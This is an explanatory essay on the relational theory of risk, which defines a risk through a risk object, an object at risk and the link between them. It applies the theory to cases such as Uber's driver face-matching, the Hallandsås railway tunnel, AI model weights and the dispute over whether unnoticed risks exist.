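# The relational theory of risk and AI harms: risk objects, objects at risk and risk actors

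## What risk usually means, and where the relational theory comes from

The relational theory of risk, which comes from anthropology and organisation studies, describes how people come to regard something as a risk. In *A relational theory of risk*, Boholm and Corvellec (2011) argued that a risk arises when an observer links something that looks threatening to something the observer values and thinks the threat could damage. Researchers have since used the idea to study railway planning, the dealings between finance and the state in Germany and, from 2025, artificial intelligence.

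The ride-hailing company Uber uses facial recognition to verify its drivers' identities. Suppose the software fails to recognise a genuine driver and locks her out of her account. Uber's staff might log a fault in a security control and worry about passengers' trust or a lawsuit. The driver has lost a day's work and, if the software fails more often on faces like hers, equal treatment as well. In *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026) used the Uber system as a test case for their machine-readable vocabulary of AI risks. They note that the system has harmed certain demographic groups and led to violations of fundamental rights. The company and the driver agree about what happened, but they would list different risks. This difference shows why someone might want a theory of what makes something a risk, and to whom.

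### The standard definitions

Most safety work defines risk by how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) take this definition from ISO/IEC Guide 51, on which many international product safety standards are based, and apply it to AI. They distinguish the hazard, meaning the source of the risk, from the harm, meaning the bad outcome. A developer that publishes its model's score on a test of hacking skill has therefore measured a proxy for the hazard but not yet the risk, because a risk estimate has to include the likelihood and severity of harm.

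Engineers often calculate risk by multiplying the probability of an undesired event by its consequences. This is the usual formula, and it appears in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page in an engineering textbook. If the consequences are in euros and the probability is per year, the risk is in euros per year.

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, thought this misleading. The two were engineering consultants, and many of their examples come from nuclear power. Take a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of losing €10 million and a 1-in-10 yearly chance of losing €10,000. Both come to €1,000 a year, and hardly anyone would call them the same risk. Kaplan and Garrick proposed to keep the parts separate, as answers to three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each answer supplies one member of a triplet, and the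 risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the measure of damage if it occurs. An analyst can sort the scenarios from least to most damaging and plot the probability of suffering at least x damage for every level x. Kaplan and Garrick call the result a risk curve. They insist that the risk is the whole curve, whereas multiplying probability by damage gives only its average. In a more refined version, they replace each probability with a distribution over how often the scenario would occur if the same course of action were repeated many times. This produces a family of curves, whose spread shows how unsure the analyst is.

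Touzet and colleagues still build on the triplet for AI, and it is an improvement on a single number. The third column is a problem in the Uber case, though, because someone has to decide what counts as damage before anyone can fill in x.

Kaplan and Garrick came close to this point when they said that risk is relative to the observer. Their example is a man in Los Angeles who would have said that reaching into his mailbox was no risk, because he didn't know that someone had put a rattlesnake in it. Anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. But these observers differ in what they know, and Kaplan and Garrick argue that two rational people with identical evidence must assess the risk identically.

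People with the same evidence might plausibly agree on scenarios and probabilities, but it doesn't follow that they would agree on damage. Uber's managers and the driver could share every log file, agree on the error rate, and still enter different things in the x column. Even the paper's own example of uncertainty without risk depends on what counts as damage. Kaplan and Garrick write that an heir who doesn't yet know whether he will receive $1 million or $2 million is uncertain, but would hardly say he faces a risk. An heir who has already signed a contract to spend $1.5 million would say he does. The probabilities are the same for both heirs, but they stand to lose different things.

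Kaplan and Garrick's account can be defended in two ways. First, they allow x to have several dimensions, such as lives lost and property lost, so one table could list both Uber's damage and the driver's. Second, they hold that a risk can be judged acceptable or unacceptable only together with the costs and benefits that come with it, which gives values a place later, at the decision stage. Both defenses work once someone has named the dimensions, but neither gives the analyst a way to choose them.

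Critics of reactor safety studies complained that no list of scenarios is ever finished. Kaplan and Garrick answered by adding a category, "other", for everything the analysts had not thought of. They estimated its frequency from the fact that nothing in it had happened yet, reasoning that the analysts would have listed anything that had. That reasoning can fail for a lockout of genuine drivers. It could happen every week, in plain view, and analysts who count only impostors as damage would still not list it.

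Wall (2011), in *The Kaplan and Garrick Definition of Risk*, reached a related conclusion by applying the triplet to managers' decisions in decision analysis. Wall found that the three questions need a fourth, about the decision maker's preferences. The new triple consists of an outcome Y, its probability and v(Y), the payoff that this decision maker attaches to it. On Wall's account, there is no risk to quantify without knowing those preferences. This fixes the formula for a manager who already knows what the firm values, but it doesn't explain where the preferences come from or how to account for people who bear the outcome but don't make the decision.

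### Harm in the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines risk almost word for word as Guide 51 does, as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The definition appears in the Act's list of terms, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. As enacted, before the amendments of July 2026, the list defines 68 terms but does not define "harm".

Other passages specify what counts as harm and what the law protects. A recital in the text from the Council of the EU explains that harm may be material or immaterial, and may be physical, psychological, societal or economic. Article 1, as reproduced in ETO's archive of AI laws, states that the law is there to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Legislators chose that list, and if they had chosen a different one, the definition of risk could cover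 different events without any change to its wording.

Golpayegani and colleagues ran into this when they tried to combine the Act with the standards that companies use to comply with it. ISO 31073, an international vocabulary of risk management, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. The objectives are an organisation's own, and the effect may be good or bad. An analyst who follows the ISO wording would ask what the lockout does to Uber's goals, while one who follows the Act would ask what it does to the driver's health, safety and rights. To accommodate both, Golpayegani and colleagues separate a "consequence", the direct outcome that affects objectives, from an "impact", the further effect on individuals, groups, society or the environment. Touzet and colleagues also had to decide whose losses counted before they could settle on a definition. They set aside ISO 31000,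 a companion standard with the same definition, partly because it concerns risk to the organisation, whereas the risks of advanced AI reach society at large.

The standard definitions are still valid, and they can safely leave the judgement about what counts as harm unstated when everybody agrees on it. For example, one of the best-known sets of risk curves, from the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, has fatalities along the horizontal axis, and everybody agrees that deaths are a harm. Stating the judgement matters more when the possible harms include lost income, unfair treatment or damage to trust, and when different people suffer them.

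*The role of valuation practices for risk identification* (Boholm and Corvellec, 2015) describes professionals taking that step. At a one-day meeting in March 2007, about fifteen Swedish railway officials and consultants set out to identify the risks of planning a new stretch of line near Trollhättan. The organisers introduced risk as the product of consequence and probability, then asked each participant to write risks on sticky notes and assign each one to a domain of consequence, such as time, economy, environment or trust among partners. Participants immediately asked whether risks counted if the Rail Administration could not influence them, and whether heavy rain was a risk. An official answered that the group should keep to what project planning could affect. Three weeks later the notes had become a list of 125 risks. The formula had not settled which risks belonged on the list, and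 the official's answer, which followed the limits of the organisation's own job, settled a good part of that question. The study covers one project and a handful of meetings, so it cannot establish how often such sorting happens, but in this case competent people with the standard definition in front of them needed something more before they could use it.

### Culture, objects and harms

Social scientists had been asking for decades how that sorting happens. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave an influential answer in 1982. As von Scheve and Lange (2023) summarise it in *Risk entanglement and the social relationality of risk*, social institutions draw people's attention to some risks and away from others. On this view, the dangers people worry about, and whether they see a situation as risky at all, depend heavily on the kind of society they live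 in and much less on their individual temperament.

Douglas and Wildavsky sorted societies along two dimensions. "Group" is how much institutions absorb individuals and shape their choices. "Grid" is how much rules imposed from outside constrain the way people live. They expected each combination to produce its own pattern of worry, but surveys have found only weak associations between these categories and what people fear. Their broader claim, that selection among dangers is social, does not depend on the two dimensions. But it describes whole societies, so it does little to explain why a driver and a manager in the same city disagree about one piece of software.

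The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner worked at a much smaller scale, analyzing individual statements of risk. In 1992 he found that each contains at least three elements: an object that supposedly poses the risk, a putative harm, and an alleged causal link between them. A statement that lacks any of these is not a statement of risk. In the Uber case, the object is the face-matching software, the harm is the driver's loss of work, and the link is that a failed match leads to a blocked account.

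Hilgartner also argued that people have to build these elements. They must first pick something out as an object and then connect it to a harm. "Object" is a broad term here, and Boholm and Corvellec's examples include lightning, mobile phones and smoking. Building the connection can take a great deal of work, and others can dispute it at every stage. Von Scheve and Lange give the example of climate change, which people often cannot perceive directly. It became a prominent risk through scientific evidence and political argument, and some people still reject the connection.

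Hilgartner's account helps with half of the Uber problem. It explains that the software could turn from a security measure into a source of danger because someone argued that it caused harm. Hilgartner gives less attention to the harm itself. His term "putative harm" covers both the damage and the thing that suffers it, and he takes for granted that the thing was worth protecting. A driver's lost shift is a harm only to people who think her income matters, and Hilgartner did not explain how people come to that judgement.

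Boholm and Corvellec cite two earlier writers who noticed that risk involves value. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher wrote in 1983 that there is no risk assessment without normative evaluation, and the sociologist Eugene Rosa defined risk in 1998 as a situation in which something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Boholm and Corvellec consider these accounts incomplete because they don't explain how a particular thing came to be valued, or by whom.

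Their 2011 theory therefore distinguishes the valued thing, the "object at risk", from the "risk object" that threatens it. In 2023 von Scheve and Lange extended the theory from objects to people, arguing that parties become related to one another through what each fears and wants to protect. In 2025 a report from the University of California, Berkeley, applied the theory to AI, with an example in which several parties look at the same kind of error.

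Three of those parties are developers, deployers and end-users. A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model in its own product, service or work, as an airline does when it puts a chatbot on its website. An end-user is a person who uses the resulting system and relies on its output. The AI Act defines the parties slightly differently. Its main term is "provider", which covers anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. So a firm that builds a chatbot on somebody else's model and sells it under its own brand is a deployer of the model but, under the Act, the provider of the chatbot.

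Some of the people an AI system affects fit none of these descriptions. Golpayegani and colleagues use the term "AI subject" for anyone who is subject to or affected by the use of AI. Another of their test cases is VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry uses to assess the risk of domestic violence. Its errors have affected the health and safety of victims, who don't have to use the software to be affected by it.

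The error in the Berkeley report's example is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact. For instance, a chatbot might cite a court case that never took place and include a date and a judge's name.

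## Risk objects, objects at risk and the link between them

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents and it returns an invented court case. If she calls the false citation a risk, she is making three claims. The first is that the citation could do damage. The second is that something she cares about, such as her client's appeal, could be damaged. The third is that the citation could damage the appeal if she pastes it into a brief, nobody checks it, and the judge looks it up.

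Boholm and Corvellec's 2011 theory has three parts: the risk object, the object at risk and the link between them, which they call the relationship of risk. They trace risk to "situated cognition", the thinking of particular people in a particular setting. The size of the risk is a separate question.

In their 2015 report, Boholm and Corvellec wrote that the risk object, the object at risk and the link between them each gain their identity from their connection with the others, so none of the three comes first. Groundwater under a hill, for example, becomes a risk object only when somebody wants to keep a tunnel dry.

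### The risk object

Boholm and Corvellec think every risk object comes about when people emphasise the traits that are hazardous in some circumstances and play down the others. One of their examples is the "dangerous dog". A dog can keep its owner company, herd sheep, shed hair, bark at burglars and bite. Someone who calls it dangerous emphasises the biting and plays down the rest. People do the same with guns, nuclear waste, business competitors and new laws.

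Whether a dog is a threat depends on its circumstances as much as its traits. A dog asleep behind a fence has the same teeth as one running loose near a toddler, so a person who calls "the dog" a threat has usually pictured a particular situation as well. The owner and the postal worker may describe the same dog differently and both be truthful, because the owner is thinking of ten years of living with it and the postal worker is thinking of one encounter at the gate.

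The choice of trait also affects how people respond. If the threat is a breed, a town might ban it. If the threat is dogs running loose, the town will want leads and fences, and if the threat is careless owners, the town might require a licence. People can agree that dogs bite and still disagree about which of these is the risk object.

Boholm and Corvellec prefer "risk object" to "hazard", the usual word in safety work. "Hazard" suggests that the danger is in the thing itself, where an inspector could find it. "Risk object" makes it easier to remember that somebody singled the thing out as a threat and could have described it otherwise. A chemist could fairly object that chlorine gas burns the lungs of anyone who breathes enough of it, however it is described.

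*An ontological analysis of risk in Basic Formal Ontology* (2025) shows how to keep both ideas. Basic Formal Ontology is a general vocabulary for sorting things into kinds so that databases can share information. It distinguishes dispositions, which depend on a thing's physical make-up, from roles, which depend on its situation. Glass has a disposition to break, while a person has the role of student only because they are enrolled at a school. The paper treats risk as a role, relative to an agent who wants to avert some outcome. But whatever has the role must also have a disposition and be able to help cause the outcome. On this view, the chlorine has a disposition to burn lungs, but it has the role of a risk only relative to someone who wants to avoid burned lungs.

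This works well for gases and dogs. It is harder to apply to a new law, which Boholm and Corvellec list as a possible risk object but which isn't material. The 2025 analysis leaves open whether non-material things can bear risks, and it offers its conditions as sufficient for risk without claiming they are necessary.

### The object at risk

A thing becomes an object at risk when people value it and believe it could lose that value. Boholm and Corvellec's examples include life, nature, principles, money, chief executives, companies and nations. An object can lose value without being destroyed, as when a scandal damages a company's reputation.

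Earlier writers on risk and value had left open where the worth of an object at risk comes from. In *Organisational risk as it derives from what managers value*, Corvellec (2010) looked for the answer in managers' daily work and argued that what they value follows from how they organise that work. For instance, a manager who has to report on punctuality every month will probably come to see a delay as a loss, whatever she thought about delays before she took the job.

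The 2015 report extends this to whole organisations. According to the report, people settle what matters together and over time, partly by arguing and partly through contracts, standards, slogans and tables that preserve earlier judgements. Worth therefore depends on more than private taste. Von Scheve and Lange add that communities share many of their objects at risk and that some may be common to all humans. The theory therefore allows for much agreement about risk. For example, two people who value their health and think smoking damages it see the same risk.

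Even people can be assigned unequal worth as objects at risk. In *The Sounds of Silence*, Agevall Gross, Thulin and colleagues (2024) interviewed sixteen people who support victims of domestic violence in Sweden about their work during the COVID-19 pandemic. They point out that a society's shared beliefs determine who counts as an "ideal victim", worthy of support and protection. If that is right, two women could face the same violence, but people who could help might see only one as an object at risk.

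The term "object at risk" resembles "value at risk", a standard measure in finance, and Boholm and Corvellec take care to separate them. Value at risk is a number. It is the loss that a portfolio should not exceed over a given period, at a chosen level of confidence. If L is the loss and the confidence level is 99%, then value at risk is the amount V for which

P(L > V) = 1%

A fund that holds €100 million in shares and has a one-day value at risk of €2 million should expect to lose more than €2 million on about one trading day in a hundred, assuming that losses vary smoothly.

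The object at risk is whatever carries the loss, which here is the portfolio. The two ideas both involve imagining a loss of value after a bad event. But an analyst can calculate V only after someone has decided that the portfolio is what to worry about. A pensioner who depends on the fund might name her retirement as the object at risk, and she could learn little about that from the €2 million figure. An object at risk also doesn't need a price. A family farm has one, but the family may not consider it a good measure of what they would lose.

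### Three conditions on the link

Boholm and Corvellec argue that a relationship of risk must be contingent and causal, and must involve action or decision. A dog and a child therefore don't make a risk just by living in the same town.

A contingent relationship concerns what might happen under conditions that the observer imagines. Several of these conditions may be uncertain at once. Von Scheve and Lange mention whether the risk object appears at all (as with a hurricane), how often or how long the object at risk is exposed to it (as with a pathogen), and how much harm it then does.

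This condition is not met when a council has signed the contract for a new road and a crew will fell an old oak in its path on Tuesday. No "what if" remains, so people who love the oak face a loss rather than a risk. A month earlier, when the council was still choosing between two routes, the oak was at risk.

The relationship must also be causal, so the observer needs some account of how the risk object could damage the object at risk. Similarity or closeness between the two is not enough. For example, the needle on a ship's barometer drops before a storm that may sink the ship, but the needle does not threaten the ship, and removing the barometer would not make the ship safer.

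The theory is less clear about how good the causal account has to be. Boholm and Corvellec wrote in 2015 that it must establish that the risk object actually has the potential to threaten the object at risk, but they accept conjectures and narratives as ways to establish this, alongside laboratory tests and probabilistic models. Von Scheve and Lange read the theory as allowing causal reasoning from folklore or religion, although science has a privileged position. This loose reading suits a theory about how people come to consider something a risk. A farmer who believes that a curse on his well will sicken his cattle has a causal account, and so a relationship of risk. Read this way, the condition rules out coincidences but hardly any sincere fears.

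The Swedish support workers had to base much of their account on conjecture. When the pandemic began, they prepared for more calls for help, because restrictions would keep women at home with violent partners and away from the workplaces and friends that gave them some respite. Instead, they received fewer calls. This worried the staff, although it could have meant that there was less violence. Agevall Gross and colleagues review earlier studies in which support workers took a drop in calls to mean that isolated women could not reach out.

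A Swedish survey covering March to December 2020 gave the workers' fear some support. It found that more people than before had suffered violence, and that violence was most common among people spending more time at home than usual. But of those who reported psychological violence, a third said it had increased during the pandemic, half said it had stayed the same and 13% said it had decreased. The workers had to act on a relationship of risk well before anyone had these figures.

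The last condition is that the relationship involves action or decision. Von Scheve and Lange describe this as an account of what people do, or fail to do, that helps the risk object reach the object at risk. A gamma-ray burst, an intense flash of radiation from a distant star, does not meet this condition. One could conceivably strike the Earth and damage its atmosphere, so the threat is contingent and causal. But nobody's choices make the burst more or less likely, and at present nobody could do much to reduce its effects. If engineers designed a shelter that worked, not building it would be a decision, and the burst would become a risk.

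This condition looks less secure than the other two. When Boholm and Corvellec restated the theory in 2015, they defined the link as contingent and causal and didn't mention decisions. *Risk, Danger, and Trust*, an article that proposes refinements to the theory, points out that some threatening relationships are dangerous rather than risky, which suggests that the original version had not drawn this line clearly enough. The article also argues that people who see a thing as a risk object will want to exclude it only if they choose to distrust it. A dog owner can know what the dog's teeth could do and still decide to trust the dog.

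Someone other than the observer can make the decision. For a farmer who lives above a tunnel, the condition is met because someone else chose to dig it.

### The tunnel through Hallandsås

The railway along Sweden's west coast crosses a ridge called Hallandsås, and for nearly a century the crossing was a bottleneck. The solution was a pair of parallel tunnels, each 8.7 kilometres long. Sturk, an engineer at the contractor Skanska, gives the builders' account in *Hallandsås Tunnel*. The ridge turned out to be a bad place for tunnels because its rock ranges from solid to completely weathered, and many parts are full of cracks that hold large quantities of water.

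Work began in 1992, and groundwater soon poured into the northern tunnels. The water level fell in the ridge and in nearby wells.

Boholm and Corvellec used this leak to show how two groups can assign opposite roles to the same thing. For the engineers, the groundwater was the risk object and the tunnel was the object at risk, because water coming through the walls endangered its integrity. For the farmers, the tunnel was the risk object because it was draining the ridge and making the soil above less fertile. Their object at risk was the land and its harvest.

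Both relationships meet the three conditions. Further damage was possible but not certain, each group could explain how it would happen, and someone had decided to dig. The two groups could even have agreed on every measurement. The same water threatened the tunnel by leaking in and the farm by leaving the ground. A single entry for "groundwater leakage" in a table of risks would have hidden that there were two risks, with different objects at risk.

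The finished line can carry up to 24 trains an hour, compared with four on the old one, and trains can travel at 200 kilometres an hour, up from 80. Goods trains can carry twice the load. These benefits gave the tunnel its value to the railway, and all of them depended on the tunnel staying intact.

The farmers' side is harder to quantify. Sjölander-Lindqvist (2004), in *The effects of environmental uncertainty on farmers' sense of locality and futurity*, studied how local people reacted to the tunnel, which ran through the largest groundwater reservoir in southern Sweden. Residents talked about the landscape, traditional knowledge and a place where people had lived for generations, and the project put both the community's present and its future in question. "The harvest" is therefore a rather incomplete description of their object at risk. Compensation for one bad year might cover the lost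 crop without helping a family that wondered whether its children could farm there.

The threat also seems to have changed what people valued. *Local Environment at Stake*, a thesis on the tunnel, found that the building work strengthened local identity among the affected residents and prompted talk about local history and shared memories. This fits the idea that the parts of a risk form together. The residents cared about the ridge before the drilling started, but may have cared about it differently once they thought they could lose it.

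Sjölander-Lindqvist (2005), in *Conflicting perspectives on water in a Swedish railway tunnel project*, found that the two groups differed in how they understood the groundwater, as well as in what they valued. She describes the groundwater as a "boundary object", something that lies on the border between two groups and that each understands in its own way. The builders understood the water in technological terms. The residents' understanding came from experience, and the water also had symbolic meaning for them. It would be natural for them to regard the groundwater itself as an object at risk, and not just as a means of growing crops. In that case, the tunnel and the water would each be the risk object for one group and the object at risk for the other.

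One party can also treat the same thing as both a risk object and an object at risk. On a later page about the project, Skanska describes an environmental permit that limits how much water may leak into the tunnel, and programmes that monitor groundwater and watercourses. By then the builders had to protect the groundwater as well as guard the tunnel against it. They may not have valued it as the residents did, since a builder might protect the water mainly to keep the permit. Skanska calls the impact temporary and explains that the groundwater level falls as the boring machine passes and then recovers. This may have been irrelevant to people who thought of the place in terms of generations.

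The sealant brought in another object at risk. Ordinary sealing materials could not get into the finest cracks, so the builders tried a chemical based on acrylamide, which is toxic until its molecules bond into chains. The water flowed so strongly that some of the acrylamide never bonded. In October 1997 people discovered that it had run into local streams, where it killed fish and paralysed cattle that drank the water. Work stopped, and the tunnel did not open to trains until December 2015.

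Eurofound's *Lack of organisation found to have caused work environment scandal* (1998), a report from the EU agency for living and working conditions, focuses on the tunnel workers, whom the story of engineers and farmers leaves out. The sealant was harmful to their health, and in November 1998 a government commission criticised almost all the parties for failing in their responsibilities for the work environment. The accounts also differ on the water. Eurofound wrote that the sealant "destroyed the groundwater", whereas Sturk writes of polluted streams and concern about drinking water.

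| Who sees the risk | Risk object | Object at risk | How the harm could happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunnel engineers | Groundwater | The tunnel | Water leaks through the walls and weakens the structure |
| Farmers | The tunnel | Land and harvest | The tunnel drains the ridge and the soil becomes less fertile |
| People concerned with the work environment | The sealant | Workers' health | Workers come into contact with acrylamide that has not bonded |

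### Aspen and the Hoover Dam

At Hallandsås, each group identified its own risk object, object at risk and link between them. In two American cases that Boholm and Corvellec discuss, one group saw a risk and another did not, because one of these parts was missing.

The Environmental Protection Agency considered the lead in old mining waste a threat to the people of Aspen, Colorado, but residents rejected the link. A resident could accept that lead is poisonous, and care about her children's health as much as any official did, and still deny that this waste would harm them. Neither a leaflet about the dangers of lead nor an appeal to think of the children would have persuaded her. She would want to know whether and how lead was getting from the ground into children.

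In *Dis-Ag-reement*, Boholm, Arvidsson and colleagues found two ways of resisting a link in a Swedish controversy over antibacterial silver, which manufacturers add to products to kill bacteria. Some participants denied that the silver was a risk object. Others credited it with reducing risk. Unlike the reply in Aspen, people can make this second reply without disputing any evidence of harm. It makes bacteria the risk object and silver the protection against them, and leaves the audience to weigh one relationship against the other.

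Planners of a bridge near the Hoover Dam did not recognise the surrounding landscape, which Native American peoples hold sacred, as an object at risk. Better evidence about cause and effect would not have helped much, because it was already obvious that a large bridge alters the place where it stands. To recognise the risk, the planners would have had to accept that the landscape had a kind of worth that a bridge could damage without collapsing or injuring anyone.

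Timing matters because of the "what if" condition. The sacred landscape was at risk while the planners were still considering where to build. Once they had settled on the site and construction was certain, the change to the landscape was a loss rather than a risk, as with the oak. People who can get their object at risk recognised only after the decision have missed the period when someone could still have avoided the loss.

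Planning documents can also treat heritage as a risk object. The Swedish railway planners at Trollhättan listed the discovery of unknown archaeological remains as a risk because a find could delay the project. An archaeologist would presumably have seen the remains as an object at risk.

### The same reversal in AI

The Berkeley report *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists risk objects for the most advanced AI models. They include a model's capabilities, such as autonomy, persuasion and access to tools; its failures, such as bias; and features of the setting in which people use it, such as the number of users. The choice of risk object affects the remedy. Someone who worries about persuasion may want to change the model, while someone who worries about the number of users could limit its release without changing it.

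The report is less careful about objects at risk, which it calls "objects of risk". It describes them as the impact on valued things, but an impact is the harm that an object at risk suffers, not the object itself. A list of impacts makes it easy to overlook who values the things harmed and why.

A model's weights can be either an object at risk or a risk object, depending on what harm people fear. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. A company that has spent heavily on training may fear that a rival will steal the weights. In that case the weights are the object at risk and the thief is the risk object. Other people may fear that someone will use the weights to attack a hospital's computers, which makes the weights the risk object and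 the hospital's patients the object at risk.

The same security measures can serve both groups, even though they worry about different things. Keeping the weights on a well-guarded server protects the company's investment and makes it harder for an attacker to get a copy. If the company publishes the weights for anyone to download, it no longer has to fear theft, but people who fear misuse have more to worry about than before. If it instead keeps the weights secret and a fire destroys every copy, the company loses what it was trying to protect, and the people who feared misuse no longer have to worry about those weights.

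## Does a risk exist if nobody has noticed it?

At Hallandsås, cattle drank acrylamide before anybody knew that the sealant had reached the streams. Most people would say that the animals were already at risk. The relational theory seems to imply otherwise, because it traces a risk to a link that an observer draws, and nobody had yet linked that water to those cattle. As an argument, the objection goes like this:

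1. On the relational theory, a risk requires an observer who links a risk object to an object at risk.
2. Some things harm people before any observer has drawn that link.
3. The theory therefore either denies that these people faced a real risk, or describes only what people believe about risk.

### Harm before anyone draws the link

The second statement is hard to deny. Builders in Sweden and elsewhere used asbestos for many years before anyone discovered that it causes cancer. Åsa Boholm discussed this case in a 2002 chapter with Celio Ferreira, nine years before she and Corvellec published their theory. Boholm and Ferreira wrote that the risk to construction workers could be said to have existed long before anyone identified it (quoted in Persson 2003, *Objektiva risker?*, Swedish for "Objective risks?"). They added that this realist view gives legitimacy to the institutions that look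 for undiscovered risks.

A company that dismissed its safety testers would know about fewer risks, but it would not have removed any. If a risk began only when somebody noticed it, dismissing the testers would remove risks, and a tester who found a flaw would have created one.

Persson points out that people talk of discovering risks and of being wrong about them. A defender of the theory could accept that asbestos injured the builders but say that "risk" is the wrong word for their situation before the discovery, which would conflict with this usage. One of Persson's examples is Pettenkofer, a doctor who denied that bacteria cause disease and drank a test tube of cholera bacteria in public to prove his point. He stayed well, but he still took a risk, and "harm" can't replace the word here because no harm occurred.

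Robert Koch had already linked the bacteria to cholera when Pettenkofer swallowed them, so someone had noticed the risk. But if another person had swallowed the same bacteria from a well before Koch's discovery, and had also been lucky, it would be odd to say that only Pettenkofer took a risk.

### What the observer contributes

The claim that a risk requires an observer could mean that someone has to draw a link before a thing is a risk, or before people consider it one. Boholm and Corvellec's wording fits both readings. They write that risk "emerges from situated cognition", which sounds like a claim about what risk is, but they also present the theory as an answer to why and how something "is considered a risk". The objection has force against the claim about what risk is. Few people would dispute the other reading, on which nobody considered asbestos a risk until someone connected it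 to harm.

Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, explains how an observer could be necessary without creating the risk. Somebody has to attribute a risk, but whether the attribution is true depends on how things are. Similarly, astronomers had to decide what counts as a planet, but Neptune was orbiting the sun before anyone saw it.

The observer also doesn't have to be there at the time. A doctor today can link the dust on a building site in 1950 to the lungs of the men who breathed it. This gives the relational theory an answer for every past case a critic can name, because the critic draws the link by naming it. But the doctor is right only because of what the dust could do to lungs in 1950, when nobody was drawing the link. So the theory still relies on facts that hold whether or not anyone has noticed them.

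### The dispute over whether risk is real

Risk researchers have argued for decades about whether a risk exists if nobody has noticed it. According to *Hard facts and erratic people* (Adams, 1997), the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, once failed to produce a report on risk management because its authors could not agree whether risk was "actual" and measurable or "culturally constructed".

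The sociologist Eugene Rosa took the realist side. In *Metatheoretical foundations for post-normal risk*, Rosa (1998) argued that the world is as it is whatever people think of it, and that some claims about it are better founded than others. Experts can therefore be wrong without every opinion being equally good. Asbestos dust on a building site fits his definition of risk from the first day, because something of human value is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. In *The logical status of risk*, Rosa (2010) reaffirmed that risk is a state of the world that does not depend on anyone perceiving it.

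In Rosa's account, risks still depend on people in other ways. Something of human value has to be at stake, and Persson quotes Rosa as writing that "risk" would have no meaning if the future were predetermined or independent of human activity. But people can value a thing without knowing what threatens it. The builders cared about their health before they had heard that asbestos was dangerous. So one can agree with Boholm and Corvellec that risk involves value but deny that a risk has to be noticed.

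The psychologist Paul Slovic wrote in 1999 that danger is real but risk is socially constructed. *The Psychology of risk* likewise says that people invented the concept of risk to help them cope with real dangers and uncertainties, so risk does not exist "out there" to be measured. Slovic could therefore say that the builders were in danger all along, and that the "risk" began when people started to assess the danger.

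Slovic's main reason is that risk assessments mix science with judgement. They do, but that doesn't show that there are no facts for them to get right or wrong. A lake has a depth even if someone guessing it from the bank gets it wrong. It is also unclear why danger would be more real than risk. A person who calls asbestos dangerous has also judged that damaged lungs are bad. If such judgements make risk a construction, they should make danger one too.

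Hansson (2010), in *Risk*, rejected both objectivism and subjectivism about risk, arguing that each had tried to simplify a complex concept by leaving part of it out. Hansson held that risk involves both facts and values and has objective and subjective components, so the task is to identify the components in a given statement and see how they fit together. For asbestos, whether the fibres cause cancer is a question of fact, but how bad a cancer at seventy is compared with an injury at thirty is partly a question of value. Hermansson (2012), in *Defending the Conception of "Objective Risk"*, similarly accepted that every risk involves value judgements and can be described in several ways, but argued that researchers should keep objectivity as an ideal.

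The risk researchers Terje Aven and Ortwin Renn had a different complaint about Rosa. They argued in *On risk defined as an event where the outcome is uncertain* (2009) that if risk is a state of the world, nobody can call it high or low or compare two options. A sealed asbestos panel and one that someone is sawing in half might both be situations in which health is at stake, but people want to say that the second is the greater risk. Aven and Renn therefore proposed that risk is the uncertainty about, and severity of, the consequences of an activity for something that humans value.

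This complaint doesn't seem to refute Rosa's definition. A state of the world could have a degree of risk without being one, just as a mountain has a height. Rosa replied in 2010 that Aven and Renn had confused what exists with what people know about it, and that a definition combining the two contradicts itself. In *Response to Professor Eugene Rosa's viewpoint to our paper*, Aven and Renn (2010) answered that he had misdescribed their work. They granted that keeping the two apart is attractive, but maintained that his definition causes difficulties that theirs avoids.

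Rosa was right to raise uncertainty as a problem, because it seems to require someone who is uncertain. Aven (2010) tried to answer this in *A holistic framework for conceptualising and describing risk*, arguing that no one would dispute that a fire exists independently of the person assessing it, or that the future is unknown, and that risk is therefore objective in the sense of "broad inter-subjectivity". This comes close to saying that risk is objective because everyone would agree about it, which is weaker than what Rosa wanted. But it is enough for the asbestos case, because the builders' future health was unknown whether or not anyone suspected the dust.

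Aven also separates risk from descriptions of risk, which is probably the most useful idea in the exchange. In a podcast from the University of Stavanger (2025), he accepts that the results of a risk assessment are social constructions, since people make them in a particular social setting, but he denies that the concept of risk has to be one too. Much of what Slovic wrote is persuasive as an account of descriptions of risk.

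### The werewolf reply

Boholm and Corvellec argue that their theory doesn't make risk a matter of opinion. People construct risks, but the link they draw between a risk object and an object at risk has to be consistent with what people know about cause and effect. For example, nobody today can credibly claim to be at risk of turning into a werewolf.

This is a good answer to the criticism that any fear counts on this theory. It also tightens the looser reading, on which a farmer's belief in a curse was enough for a relationship of risk. But the answer depends on the words "today" and "credibly". Courts in sixteenth-century Europe tried people as werewolves, and a villager of the time could have made the claim and had neighbours believe it. If credibility is all that matters, that villager was at risk. Denying this requires a standard beyond what people at the time accept.

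The reply also does little to account for risks that nobody has noticed, because it only limits which links people may draw and can't supply the ones they have missed. Requiring links to fit current knowledge can even count against a true claim. Aven imagines an analyst in the 1970s who puts the probability that an offshore diver will develop health problems over the next thirty years at 1%. There were no strong signs of trouble at the time, but many divers later became seriously ill. A diver who insisted in 1975 that the work would ruin his health might well have been right, even though his claim went beyond the knowledge of the day.

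### A flaw nobody has found

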